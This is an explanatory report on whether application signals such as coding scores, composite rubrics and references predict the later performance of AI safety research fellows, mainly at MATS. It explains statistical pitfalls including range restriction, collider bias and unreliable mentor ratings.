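# What admissions signals predict later success in AI safety research

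## How AI safety programs choose applicants and what data they keep

An AI safety research fellowship is a short placement, usually paid and full-time, in which someone new to the field does a research project under an experienced mentor. The field studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and its projects range from experiments on language models to mathematics and government policy. Applicants include undergraduates, PhD students, software engineers and policy officials, and they far outnumber the places. Programs choose among them using a form, a test score or two, a couple of references and perhaps half an hour of conversation, which is fairly little information. There is little public evidence on whether any of it predicts how a fellow's research turns out, and what exists is recent.

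MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is among the best known of these programs. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's web page *Summer 2022*. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors over 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. Anthropic runs the four-month Anthropic Fellows program, which pays $3,850 a week in the United States. Pivotal Research brings about 25 fellows to London for nine weeks. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes ten weeks in Cambridge, England. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) concentrates on policy, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers three months on a project the fellow chooses.

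Getting into these programs has become much harder. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Pivotal puts its own rate at around 3% and that of similar programs at 1–5%. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), written by an applicant to seven programs, gives secondhand rates of about 1% for ERA and 18% for SPAR, which is online and unpaid. Small differences between these rates mean little because programs count applicants differently. For example, the 4.3% at MATS rises to about 7% if only people who finished every stage are counted.

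### What programs ask for

A signal here is anything a program knows about an applicant when it chooses, such as publications, earlier research projects and degrees. Many programs also use a timed coding test, often one from the company CodeSignal, scored out of 600. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* explains that referees fill in a form with MATS's own questions instead of writing a letter. ERA uses essays to cut the field to roughly the top 20%, then contacts referees only when it invites someone to a second interview. Pivotal's shortlisted candidates record a short video interview, do a task set by the mentor they hope to work with, and then have a personal interview. Anthropic's process includes technical assessments and a research discussion, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* adds that candidates submit samples of their work and explain why they are interested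 in a research area.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* lists three ways MATS tried to measure applicants' motivation for the summer 2026 cohort. Applicants checked off the AI safety courses, programs and organizations they had been involved with, and reported how long they had been engaged with the subject. They also put a set of AI risks in order, and MATS scored the order from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering.

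Some mentors want to see research before they commit. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a problem in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) and write up what they learned. About 32 then do five weeks of paid exploration online, and the eight or so with the best projects go on to the full program. This provides a far larger sample of someone's work than most programs collect. By yeedrag's count, applying to MATS took 22 hours and applying to ERA took three and a half. Programs also sometimes use the same evidence. Astra, another fellowship in Berkeley, accepts the same coding score and references as MATS, so a poor result on one coding test can hurt an applicant at both.

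### The MATS 10.0 process

MATS fellows belong to streams, each led by a mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda. For years, the streams chose their own fellows. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes answering separate sets of questions for 13 mentors, a few of whom also asked for a coding test or a timed exercise. The resulting records are hard to compare because two applicants may have answered none of the same questions. Cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, was the first in which MATS reviewed all applicants centrally before the streams considered them.

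MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for each step. In Stage 1, 2,203 people described their background and motivation and picked one or more research tracks. A large language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and 1,991 advanced. In Stage 2, a language model graded each applicant's materials against written rubrics. Only 804 people reached Stage 3, the largest drop in number at any step, and they then applied to particular streams. The streams showed interest in 519 of them, for instance by inviting them to an interview or a work test, and put 189 on at least one list of wanted applicants, which MATS calls being "ranked". Of those 189, 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers and 63 were waitlisted.

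Most applicants, 1,683 of them, chose the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems. For this track the Stage 2 grades went into a single composite score:

composite = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The relevance multiplier discounts research experience that is less relevant to the chosen streams. It is 1.0 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. The composite runs from 0 to 4.

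Suppose an applicant has published strong work in a neighboring field. The grader gives her research a 4 and rates its relevance as adjacent, which reduces the score to 4 × 0.85 = 3.4. She gets 3 for machine learning, 4 for software and 2 for mathematics, so her weighted technical score is 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 3.1. She gets 3 for soft skills. Her composite score is then 0.50 × 3.4 + 0.35 × 3.1 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.235. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports an average of 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached Stage 3, so she would have scored well above that average.

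The relevance label has a large effect on the total in this formula. Her total would have dropped to 2.735 if the grader had called the same research distant, and risen to 3.535 if the grader had called it direct. That gap of 0.8 is wider than the 0.6 gap between the worst and best possible marks for soft skills. According to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS chose the weights by judgment rather than deriving them from the records of past fellows.

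Fourteen applicants advanced despite their composite scores because their coding scores were in the top 10%, and another 133 advanced because the language model had recommended them for particular streams. The policy and governance tracks used a different rubric, which MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes. It assesses analytical communication instead of technical execution and applies two relevance multipliers to research skills, one for policy and one for technical work.

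### Correlation, R² and AUC

Research on selection repeatedly uses three statistics to describe how strongly a signal is related to an outcome, meaning something measured later, such as a mentor's rating of a fellow. Psychologists call the strength of this relationship predictive validity.

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. The usual version, r, is calculated from the values themselves, while ρ (rho) uses only their rank order. Suppose five fellows rank first to fifth on a test, and their mentors later rank those same fellows second, first, fourth, third and fifth. The two rankings nearly agree, so ρ is 0.8. If the mentors had exactly reversed the test order, ρ would be −1. If the two rankings were unrelated, ρ would tend to be near 0, though with only five people it could take almost any value by chance.

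R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a signal, or a set of signals, accounts for. Suppose two fellows without publications get ratings of 5 and 7, and two with publications get 7 and 9. Someone who didn't know which fellows had publications would guess the average, 7, for all four, and the squared errors would add up to 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. Someone who did know would guess 6 for the first pair and 8 for the second, and the squared errors would add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Knowing about publications halves the total squared error, so R² is 0.5. With one signal and a straight-line prediction, R² is the correlation squared, so a respectable-looking correlation can account for little of the variation. For example, a correlation of 0.3 gives an R² of 0.09.

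AUC, the area under the curve, suits outcomes with two values, such as admitted or not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen non-success. If two admitted applicants scored 80 and 60 and three rejected ones scored 70, 50 and 40, the admitted applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUC measures only how well the scores rank people, so an AUC of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of decisions are right.

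### Predicting admission and predicting performance

A signal can predict who gets in without predicting who does well. If a program admitted everyone whose surname begins with a letter from A to M and rejected everyone else, surnames would predict admission perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but would be useless for predicting research success. Any signal that reviewers see and give weight to will predict their decisions, whatever its merits. A signal that no reviewer looks at might predict good research and still have no link to admission.

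The CodeSignal test seems to be a case of the first kind. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, in which the coding score predicted admission with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78. The score's correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Only admitted applicants have these ratings, and that restriction alone can shrink a correlation, so the figures don't prove that coding skill is useless. They do show that the score's accuracy in predicting admission shouldn't be treated as evidence that it predicts mentors' ratings.

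The same caution applies to being ranked by a stream. A ranking draws on more information than the application form provides, since mentors often interview applicants or give them work tests before ranking them. A signal that matches the rankings therefore at least matches the judgment of people who assessed applicants more closely. But a ranking is still a forecast, so it is evidence about performance only to the extent that mentors forecast well.

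### The May 2026 analyses

Most of the MATS figures above come from one collection of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. According to its overview, the collection was meant to evaluate the 10.0 process and help design the next one (MATS, 2026). It is hosted at a generic web address rather than on MATS's own website, and MATS does not appear to have published or discussed it anywhere else. No author is named, but the writer uses "I" and works from application records and mentor ratings that only MATS would hold, which suggests someone inside the organization or working for it. The technical notes mention CLAUDE.md, a type of file that Anthropic's coding assistant reads for instructions, so an AI system probably did a good part of the analysis.

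The data MATS kept for each cohort limits what the analyses can show. The application counts below come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the other details come mainly from its *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Who reviewed applicants | Mentor evaluations on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | Streams | 95 |
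| 7.0 | 878 | Streams | 76 |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | Streams | 106 |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | Streams, with partial central review | 93 |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | Central review, then streams | None |

In a mentor evaluation, a mentor rates a fellow during the program. The admissions signals on file vary by cohort. For cohort 7.0, MATS has coding scores, education and a review of each applicant's background. For 8.0 and 9.0, it also has four scores from its own reviewers, on research independence, publication record, technical execution and AI safety motivation. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* includes only fellows with both a full set of signals and a mentor rating, which leaves 57 people from 7.0, 67 from 8.0 and 55 from 9.0. MATS also has records of alumni publications and responses from 123 alumni to a voluntary survey.

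Cohort 10.0 has the most applicants and the most detailed scoring, but it has no performance data because the analyses date from May 2026 and the program ran from June to August. Two of the collection's four parts cover only 10.0, so nearly everything in them is about who was ranked. The one partial exception is a comparison of the composite with 87 applicants' scores on a take-home test that Anthropic designed, but the applicants took that test before admission. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* summarizes this comparison.

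The collection contains inconsistencies, so it needs careful reading. The text on the applicant pool describes a modest decline over time in the share of people with doctorates, but the table above it shows a rise from 20% in 6.0 to 28% in 9.0, then a drop to 8% in 10.0. One analysis counts 638 empirical applicants at Stage 3 and another counts 791, apparently because one uses the furthest stage on record and the other uses whether a person had applied to a stream. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37 people for an analysis of 7.0 that used 57. These discrepancies look like the result of quick work and light editing rather than anything sinister, and where text and table disagree, the table is the safer guide. The analyses also make no overall correction for the number of comparisons, some of which will look impressive by chance. Instead, they check whether a result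 recurs in another cohort, which is a sensible standard, but no finding from 10.0 alone can meet it yet.

Mentors should have rated the 10.0 fellows by now, but MATS has released no results linking those ratings to the composite. In August 2026, MATS counted 631 alumni and reported that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. These totals don't show whether fellows with better test scores were more likely to stay in the field.

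The selection process has kept changing. MATS now runs three cohorts a year and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations for 11.0, which ran from late September to early December 2026. The May analyses had recommended that 11.0 drop the CodeSignal test or give it less weight. MATS kept a coding test but changed its content. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, written by a successful applicant, describes having about an hour and a half to write evaluations of a language model's output, and a similar time for a test of research taste that involved forming hypotheses and deciding which to follow up. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS asks all applicants to take a 20-minute reasoning test with the first form, and empirical applicants take a coding assessment that lasts three to five hours. The evidence on coding scores and mentor ratings comes from 7.0 to 9.0, when everyone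 took the older test.

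## How success after admission is measured

Most of the direct evidence on selection at MATS uses mentors' ratings as the outcome, so errors in the ratings become errors in the evidence. Imagine an application score that measured research ability perfectly, and mentors whose ratings depended half on ability and half on luck. The score would look mediocre next to the ratings, even though all the error came from the mentors. Psychologists describe this problem in terms of reliability, which is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences between people. When the errors are random:

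observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the outcome)

If the measure of success has a reliability of 0.5, random error shrinks correlations to about 0.71 of their true size. An admissions score that predicted success perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.71, and one with a true correlation of 0.40 would show 0.28. Errors that aren't random can inflate correlations instead. If mentors give higher marks to fellows from famous universities regardless of their work, degrees from those universities will seem to predict performance better than they do.

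### Mentor evaluations

MATS asks mentors to rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment, which roughly means commitment to reducing the risks of AI. It averages the four ratings into one number on a scale of about 1 to 10. If several mentors rated the same fellow, it averages their ratings too.

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tests whether the four ratings contain four kinds of information. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a set of related measures. For example, each fellow can be plotted as a point using two of the ratings, skill and execution. If fellows with high marks on one tend to have high marks on the other, the points form a long diagonal cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a fellow's position along it is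 close to the average of the two ratings. The second is at right angles to the first and reflects the difference between the ratings. If the ratings have a correlation of 0.6, the first component accounts for 80% of the variance (the total spread of the points) and the second for 20%.

In the MATS data, the first of the four components accounts for 60% to 69% of the variance in the four ratings, which implies a typical correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two ratings. It would account for 25% if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they always moved together. All four ratings have similar weights in this component, so it is nearly the same as their plain average. The table shows these results beside the averages that MATS gives for each cohort.

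| Cohort | Fellows rated | Variance from first component | Average rating | Range of the middle half | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 62% | 7.20 | 6.38–8.12 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 60% | 7.34 | 6.50–8.00 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 66% | 7.16 | 6.56–7.75 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 69% | 7.52 | 6.75–8.25 | 40% |

Mentors' ratings of a fellow's research ability, knowledge of the safety literature and commitment to the mission tend to move together. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor impressed by one quality rates the others higher too. But the ratings could also be accurate, if good researchers tend to learn the safety literature quickly and care about the mission. Principal component analysis can't distinguish these explanations, because it only measures how closely the ratings move together.

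Research on ordinary jobs suggests that supervisors' ratings of different aspects of performance correlate only partly because of halo, the tendency for a rater's overall impression of someone to affect each rating. *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) combined 90 years of studies and found that halo inflated these correlations by 33%, so a true correlation of 0.45 would look like 0.60. A general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance after correction for halo and three other kinds of error. A review by Viswesvaran and Ones, *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, reports no consensus on what this factor means or where it comes from, but concludes that halo alone can't explain it.

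Differences in strictness between mentors could produce the same pattern. Most mentors supervise only a few fellows, so a generous mentor's fellows will get higher marks on all four dimensions than a harsh mentor's. In the pooled data, this looks just like a difference in ability. Mentors may also have reasons to be generous, since they usually chose these fellows themselves.

Comparing different mentors' ratings of the same fellow would help check for a halo effect. If one mentor's rating of a fellow's skill correlates with another mentor's rating of that fellow's safety knowledge, a single mentor's overall impression of the fellow can't explain the correlation. The comparison would also show how reliable the ratings are. In ordinary workplaces, two supervisors' ratings of the same employee typically correlate at about 0.5. Some MATS fellows have more than one evaluation, but MATS averaged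 these in its analysis and did not report how closely they agreed.

MATS probably goes too far in concluding that predicting the average is essentially the same as predicting any one of the four ratings. The second component accounts for 21% to 23% of the variance in every cohort, according to the table in the analysis (the text gives 10% to 15%), so the ratings do differ in some consistent way. The difference may be between research ability and commitment to AI safety. For cohort 8.0, MATS found that coding scores had correlations of −0.12 with domain skill and −0.08 with research execution, but −0.33 with both safety knowledge and mission alignment. That comparison included only about 70 fellows, so it is weak evidence.

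The ratings are also a poor guide to whether fellows are getting better over time. In *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a MATS staff member wrote that mentor ratings, among other measures of technical ability, had consistently increased. But the averages in the table go up, down and up again within a range of less than 0.4 points. MATS takes this stability as a sign that the applicant pool limits the quality of fellows more than the selection process does. Alternatively, mentors may expect more as fellows improve, in which case a 7 in cohort 9.0 would indicate a stronger fellow than a 7 in cohort 6.0. Comparing fellows within a cohort is safer, but many of the differences are small. In cohort 8.0, half of all fellows had ratings within 1.2 points of one another.

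### Publications

Publications depend less on one mentor's opinion, but they take time to appear. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts papers and citations for fellows from cohort 5.0 onward. It lists at least one publication for 31 of 33 fellows in cohort 6.1 and 12 of 87 in cohort 9.0, but the later cohort's lower rate may reflect having had less time to publish.

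The numbering explains part of this gap. A cohort ending in ".1" is an extension, in which some fellows from the main program continue their research for several more months. MATS reported that it admitted people to the 2024 extension based on mentors' endorsements, outside funding and the quality of their research plans. It accepted 72% of applicants. Fellows reported that the main program had given them momentum but not results strong enough to publish, and that the extension let them finish.

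MATS's publication data lists each person under the latest cohort they attended. The 6.0 group therefore leaves out the fellows who went on to 6.1. Those fellows had passed a second round of selection and had more time to write. Combining the groups gives a fairer picture of each intake.

| Intake | Main program only, with a publication | Extension, with a publication | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
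| 5 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9 | 12 of 87 | None listed | 14% |

Time probably explains most of the remaining decline. MATS estimates that fellows from 9.0 had had about six months to publish, but even that seems too long. MATS scheduled the winter 2026 program for 5 January to 27 March, so it had been over for about six weeks when the analyses came out on 10 May. MATS's *Winter 2026* describes an extension of 6 to 12 months that begins about two weeks after the main program, so many of that intake's papers were still to be written. In a MATS survey in the third quarter of 2025, 33% of the 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 reported a publication. By May 2026, the figure for intake 8 in the publication data was 63% of 75 people. The samples differ and the survey was voluntary, but one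 would expect a rise as papers come out. A fair comparison between intakes would count only what each fellow published within a fixed period, such as 18 months after the program.

Publication rates also depend on what counts as a publication. In a 2024 survey of 72 alumni, MATS found that 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the online forum LessWrong. For the 2024 extension, MATS reported that about 75% of fellows had published in some form, including blog posts and code, while about 57% had published a peer-reviewed paper.

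Paper counts are also a poor measure of how much each person contributed. Someone who designed and ran a study gets the same credit as someone who helped with one experiment. Many MATS fellows seem to have co-authored papers with one another. When it advertised the summer 2026 program, MATS said that its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers. Its publication data, which covers only the later cohorts, credits 215 people with at least one publication. The two counts may use different definitions.

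Some useful work never becomes a paper. A fellow who joins an AI company may build safety tools that the company keeps private, and a fellow who goes into government may spend two years on a regulation that doesn't carry her name. MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Founding one might matter more than writing several papers, but a founder who stopped publishing would count as a failure in publication data.

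A yes-or-no measure of publication is less informative if a few people account for most of a program's value, because it gives them no more weight than anyone else with a single paper. MATS staff thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows in the summer 2023 cohort were responsible for most of its impact, and said that impact was hard to judge until 3 to 12 months after the program. An admissions signal could identify those fellows well and still have a low correlation with publication across the whole cohort.

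### Graded research plans

MATS fellows write a research plan during the program, explaining what danger from AI their project addresses and how. Reviewers then grade the plans. These grades come much sooner than publications and don't depend only on a fellow's own mentor, so they could be an early measure of success. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* uses rank correlations to compare the grades with the other two outcomes.

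| Cohort | Correlation with mentor evaluations | Correlation with having published |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The decline in the first column may be due to chance. With 72 fellows in the comparison for 7.0, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.44, and chance alone would often produce a gap about as large as the one between 0.23 and 0.06. MATS also changed the rubric for 9.0 and suggests that the new one may measure something mentors care less about, such as how far a project would reduce risk. Even the highest of the three correlations is weak.

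The near-zero correlations with publication are more surprising. Plan grades helped decide who entered the 2024 extension, and many fellows finish their papers during extensions. If MATS kept that rule for later cohorts, good grades should have led to more publications by giving people more time. The result for 9.0 means little because so few of its fellows had published, but that doesn't explain the results for 7.0 and 8.0.

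### What it means when outcomes disagree

Measures of performance often disagree, and not only at MATS. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis covering 37,752 people, found a correlation of 0.22 between employees' ratings of their own performance and their supervisors' ratings. Some disagreement is inevitable because every measure contains error. If plan grades and mentor ratings each had a reliability of 0.5 and measured exactly the same quality, their correlation would be about 0.5. The observed correlations are far lower, so either the measures are much less reliable than that or they largely measure different things, since a fellow can write a persuasive plan and then struggle with the experiments.

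Whether a signal predicts success depends on how success is measured. A signal might correlate with later papers but not with mentors' ratings, so its usefulness depends on which outcome the program wants. It's best to choose that outcome before looking at the data. A program that tests ten signals against three outcomes makes 30 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold it should expect one or two to appear significant even if none of the signals works.

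### Success and gain from the program

All these outcomes describe how fellows do after admission. They don't show how much of that is due to the program, and a program that wants to make a difference needs to know. Suppose it has one place and two applicants. Ana has an 80% chance of publishing a good safety paper in the next two years without the program and a 90% chance with it. Ben's chance is 20% without the program and 60% with it.

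In a hypothetical example with one place left, Ana has a 90% chance of publishing if admitted and an 80% chance if rejected, while Ben's chances are 60% and 20%. A program that selects for success will choose Ana, but admission raises her chance by only 10 percentage points and would raise Ben's by 40. The expected number of the two who publish is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 if the program admits Ana and 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 if it admits Ben. Admitting Ben would be better for the field, even though the program's alumni statistics would look worse.

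Alumni data can't settle which applicant to take. After admitting many people like Ana and many like Ben, the program would know that 90% of the first group and 60% of the second had published. Those figures fit the story above, but they fit the opposite story equally well:

| | Would publish without the program | Publishes with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First story: Ana | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
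| First story: Ben | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Second story: Ana | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Second story: Ben | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

Alumni records contain only the "with it" column, which is the same in both stories. Data on more alumni would make the 90% and the 60% more precise but would not help estimate the missing column.

Programs sometimes ask alumni what would have happened without the program. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Alumni know things about their own plans that nobody else does, but they can only guess what they would have done otherwise. "Possibly" is also a weak claim, and fewer than half of eligible alumni responded.

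It could still be reasonable to choose Ana. If her paper would be worth ten of Ben's, a gain of 10 points for her is worth more than a gain of 40 points for him. Strong applicants may also gain more from a good mentor than weaker ones do, in which case selecting for success and selecting for gain would favor the same people. Testing either claim requires information about people who didn't attend, because both are about gain. The 63 applicants whom MATS waitlisted for summer 2026 could be a first comparison group, although streams had generally preferred the people who got offers. A better test would be to choose at random among applicants whom a stream considers about equally good, then follow everyone for a few years.

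## Why a useful signal can look useless among those admitted

MATS has application data for all applicants but mentor ratings only for fellows, who are a small and unusual group. A weak correlation between a signal and ratings among fellows may mean the signal is useless, but it may also mean that selection, noisy ratings or a small cohort has hidden its value. Statistical corrections can undo some of these effects, though hiring researchers disagree about how much to correct.

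### Range restriction

Suppose every 10 extra points on a 100-point test raise a fellow's expected rating by half a point, and everything else about the fellow moves the rating up or down by about a point. Among applicants who score between 20 and 100, the test makes a difference of up to four points, which is easy to see. If the program admits only people who score above 90, the test makes a difference of at most half a point, which is less than the effect of everything else. The correlation between test scores and ratings is therefore much lower among those admitted, even though each test point still raises the expected rating by the same amount. This effect is called range restriction.

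The standard correction estimates the correlation among all applicants (r_pop) from the correlation among those admitted (r):

r_pop = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here u is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted. The formula comes from splitting the variance of fellows' ratings, set to 1, into r² from the test and 1 − r² from everything else. Scores are u times as spread out among all applicants, so the test's part grows to u²r² while the rest stays at 1 − r². The total is 1 + r²(u² − 1), and the size of the correlation among all applicants is the square root of the test's share of that total.

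With r = 0.15 and u = 2.5, the numerator is 0.375 and the denominator is √1.118, or 1.057, so the corrected correlation is about 0.35. The share of the variance that the test explains rises from about 2% to 13%.

The formula depends on three assumptions. The program must have selected on that score alone. The relation must be a straight line, so that each extra point predicts the same difference in outcome anywhere on the scale. If coding skill matters only up to some basic level, the line will be flat among fellows and the formula will miss the steeper slope at lower scores. The scatter around the line must also be the same at every score.

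The formula can't change a correlation's sign, because u and the square root are both positive. A correlation of zero stays at zero, and a negative one usually becomes more negative. For example, a u of 2.5 would turn the correlation of −0.18 for coding scores in MATS's cohort 8.0 into −0.42.

A u of 2.5 is also very high. If scores follow a bell curve, a program would have to admit the top 8% on a single score and ignore everything else to reach it. Real programs use many signals, so the restriction on any one of them is milder. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from 174 American colleges, which made offers to 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had selected on the SAT alone, u would have been 1.54. The actual u, calculated from the scores of applicants and enrolled students, was 1.2.

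| Situation | u | A correlation of 0.15 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| SAT scores at the 174 colleges | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Top half admitted on this score alone | 1.67 | 0.25 |
| Top 8% admitted on this score alone | 2.5 | 0.35 |

For MATS's coding test, u was probably closer to the top of this table than the bottom. If the test alone had decided admission, its AUC would have been 1. The actual AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 imply a u of only about 1.1, by a rough calculation that assumes scores follow a bell curve. MATS could calculate the real value, since it has the scores of both applicants and fellows.

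The composite score from cohort 10.0 shows a similar drop in predictive power. MATS found that the score's AUC for predicting which applicants streams ranked was 0.82 in the whole pool but 0.68 among those who reached Stage 3. Some of that gap arises because MATS used the composite to decide who reached Stage 3, and the whole-pool figure counts the applicants cut at that point as unranked.

### Collider bias

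Selecting on several things at once causes a different problem. Suppose nine people apply, one for each combination of coding skill and research skill from 1 to 3, so the two skills are unrelated. Later performance equals coding skill plus three times research skill, so coding helps, but much less than research does. The program doesn't know this, so it adds the two skills together and admits anyone with a total of 5 or more. The table shows how each applicant would perform.

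| | Research 1 | Research 2 | Research 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Coding 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 (admitted) |
| Coding 3 | 6 | 9 (admitted) | 12 (admitted) |

Among the three people admitted, coding and research have a correlation of −0.5, because anyone with weaker coding needed stronger research to get in. Statisticians call this collider bias. Both skills affect admission, so the two causes "collide" in a common effect, and looking only at people who were admitted creates a link between them.

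This makes coding look less valuable than it is. Coding has a correlation of 0.32 with performance among all nine applicants, but −0.19 among the three admitted. The weakest coder of the three performs better than one of the strongest because her research is better. If research counted only twice as much as coding, the correlation among those admitted would be exactly zero, and coding would look irrelevant.

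The range restriction formula makes the estimate worse here. Coding scores are 1.73 times as spread out among the nine as among the three, so the formula changes the correlation from −0.19 to −0.32, when the correct value is about +0.32.

A better approach is to compare people with the same research skill. Two of those admitted have a research score of 3, and the better coder performs one point better, which is the true value of a point of coding skill. Regression does this for larger groups by estimating what each signal adds when the others are held constant. This works only if the program recorded everything it selected on. A mentor's impression from an interview can create the same bias as a research score, but it may not have been recorded.

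A negative correlation among fellows can also mean that the program gave a useful signal too much weight. The program in the table weighted coding and research equally, though coding was worth a third as much. Near the cutoff, it therefore admitted people with weaker research because their coding scores were high. A program in this position should reduce the signal's weight but keep using it. MATS may have given coding too much weight, although the negative correlations there are small enough to be chance.

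The same kind of problem comes up in a dispute over GRE scores in physics PhD admissions, and in criticism of a Yale student group that found no link between its interview scores and fellows' later engagement.

### Unreliable ratings

We can reverse the earlier formula to correct an observed correlation for random error in ratings, dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If a signal has a correlation of 0.20 with mentor ratings and the reliability is 0.52, the corrected correlation is 0.20 / 0.72, or about 0.28.

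The 0.52 comes from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), which combined earlier studies to estimate how well two supervisors agree about an employee's overall performance. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used 132 samples and a method that stops the largest from dominating. It found a higher average of 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff, and advised against using any single figure for all jobs. Using a reliability of 0.65 instead of 0.52 raises the 0.20 to 0.25 rather than 0.28.

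In *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000), Murphy and DeShon argued that these figures don't measure reliability, because differences between raters are systematic and shouldn't count as random error. For example, one mentor may see a fellow's code every day while another mostly reads her drafts. If they disagree, both may be right about what they saw. In *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (2000), Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied that agreement between raters does indicate reliability, and that the objection would rule out the standard measurement models for job ratings.

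LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, had a more practical worry. When they applied the usual correction to several predictors at once, the predictors together accounted for a suspiciously large share of the variance in job performance. For example, if a set of signals accounts for 40% of the variance in ratings, correcting for a reliability of 0.52 raises that to 77%. Few people who have supervised researchers would believe that an application form can predict three quarters of the variance in their performance.

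The right figure for MATS will be unknown until the program reports how closely mentors of the same fellow agree. The figure may be lower than in ordinary workplaces, because research is harder to judge than many jobs and mentors rate it after only a few months.

### Small cohorts

A small sample can give a misleading correlation even with perfect ratings and no selection. If a signal is unrelated to performance, its correlation in a sample of 70 fellows will fall between about −0.24 and 0.24 in 19 cases out of 20. The coding test's correlations with mentor ratings in three MATS cohorts all fall inside that range (the MATS 7.0 sample is slightly smaller, so its range is wider).

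Small samples also hide real effects. If the true correlation is 0.15, a study of 70 fellows has about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 350 fellows, or five cohorts with 70 usable records each. MATS compared its composite with a take-home test in *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* and found a correlation of 0.05, but with 87 people the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.26.

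Correcting for range restriction doesn't solve this problem, because it widens the confidence interval as well as raising the estimate. A correlation of 0.15 among 70 fellows has a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.37. Correcting it with a u of 2.5 raises the estimate to 0.35, but the interval then runs from −0.22 to 0.71.

### The dispute over how far to correct

The choice of correction can affect the result more than the data do. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, writing for practitioners in 2023, advise correcting for reliability first and range restriction second. With a reliability of 0.52 and a u of 2.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 rises to 0.21 and then to 0.47. With a reliability of 0.65 and a u of 1.2, the same observed correlation rises to only 0.22 after both corrections.

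For more than two decades, the standard reference on choosing employees was Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998). It summarized evidence on 19 methods and gave only corrected correlations. General cognitive ability tests had a correlation of 0.51, and the paper treated them as the central method, which others might supplement. The case for correcting is that employers choose among applicants, so they need to know how well a test works in that group.

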